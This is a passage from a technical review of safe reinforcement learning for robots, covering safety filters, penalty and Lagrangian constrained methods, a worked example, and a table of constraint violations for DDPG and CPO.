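The experiments support the practical method more than the exact theorem. The theorem assumes that the filter is as permissive as possible, and neither filter is known to meet that condition in its task. Calculating such a filter exactly was impossible with more than 40 observation dimensions, because the standard method doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions. The filter that uses simulation also needs a simulator that matches the real robot, or a safety margin to cover the difference.

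### Learning speed and perception

Training can fail to reach the optimum that the theorem guarantees exists. In the earlier half-plane example, gradient training with an exact critic stalled at a reward of $-0.64$ even with the filter in the environment, although the best possible reward was 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Under its convergence claim, the learning algorithm keeps whatever guarantee it already has, and many gradient methods are guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is zero. The optimality claim assumes a policy that is already close to the best.

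Oh and colleagues explicitly leave open how quickly a policy learns with the filter in the environment. Emam and colleagues suggest that learning might be slower because the filter's corrections can change sharply near unsafe states, and a critic that scores proposed actions has to learn these changes from data. Differentiating the filter helped in their car-following task. But when Markgraf and colleagues used TD3 with no remedy for action aliasing, they got better results on most tasks with the filter in the environment. The evidence so far suggests that differentiating the filter is sometimes useful but not generally necessary.

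If a camera network feeds only the policy, the sampled gradient can train it without a derivative of the filter. That gradient can be noisy, and Oh and colleagues didn't test how well it works with images. Their policies received 40 or 72 numbers from motion sensors and a simulated laser scanner.

If a neural network locates obstacles from camera images and passes their positions to a black-box filter, it gets no gradient from the task reward through that filter. An engineer has to train it separately, for example with labelled images. This may be an advantage, because the network can't then learn to miss obstacles in order to increase the reward. But the safety proof still needs a bound on the network's errors. Kushwaha and Biron say the main difficulty in using barrier and Lyapunov methods more widely is applying them to systems with many dimensions or incomplete information about the state.

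### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The other way to avoid differentiating a filter is not to use one. Penalty and Lagrangian methods put safety into the training objective, so gradients can reach every part of the system. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return, $J_c(\theta)$ the expected total cost of unsafe events, and $d$ the budget for that cost. A penalty method maximises $J-\lambda J_c$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. A Lagrangian method also adjusts the weight during training:

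$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\left(J(\theta)-\lambda J_c(\theta)\right),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\left(J_c(\theta)-d\right)\right)$$

The step sizes are $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$. When the average cost exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ rises and the policy becomes more cautious; $\lambda$ falls when the cost is below the budget.

Suppose a robot's return equals its speed $v$, its probability of a crash per run is $v^2/10$, and the budget for that probability is 0.1. The two updates balance at $v=1$ and $\lambda=5$, where the robot crashes in one run out of ten, exactly the budget. A fixed penalty with $\lambda=50$ would reduce the speed to 0.1 and the crash probability to 0.001. No finite penalty would reduce the crash probability to zero in this example.

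The update for $\lambda$ also explains why violations are common early in training. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it stays there until the average cost exceeds the budget, so the method starts to restrain the policy only once the policy is already too dangerous.

Anderson and colleagues counted violations for two methods without a hard guarantee. One was DDPG with a penalty for violations in its reward, and the other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy while trying to keep the expected cost below a threshold. The table shows the average number of violations per training run.

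| Task | DDPG with penalty | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two-dimensional | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Noisy road, two-dimensional | 107.4 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

CPO and DDPG both violated the constraint on eight of the ten tasks, and neither was consistently safer. CPO had far fewer violations than DDPG in car racing but more than 100 times as many on the pendulum.

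Oh and colleagues found a similar result in their 2025 tests. At the common training budgets, CPO had the most violations of the four methods in Goal and the second most in Circle, behind SAC without a filter. The unfiltered SAC had no explicit penalty, but a violation ended the run, so the policy lost all later rewards. Its violations became rarer as it learned, whereas the simulating filter prevented violations from the start of training.

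The comparison with CPO is somewhat uneven. The paper states that all methods had the same model capacity, but its appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for the SAC policies. The comparison also includes no Lagrangian method, so it doesn't show how many violations an adaptive $\lambda$ would have caused. With more training, CPO matched the return of the filtered policies in Goal, but in Circle its return remained below that of the policy trained with the simulating filter.
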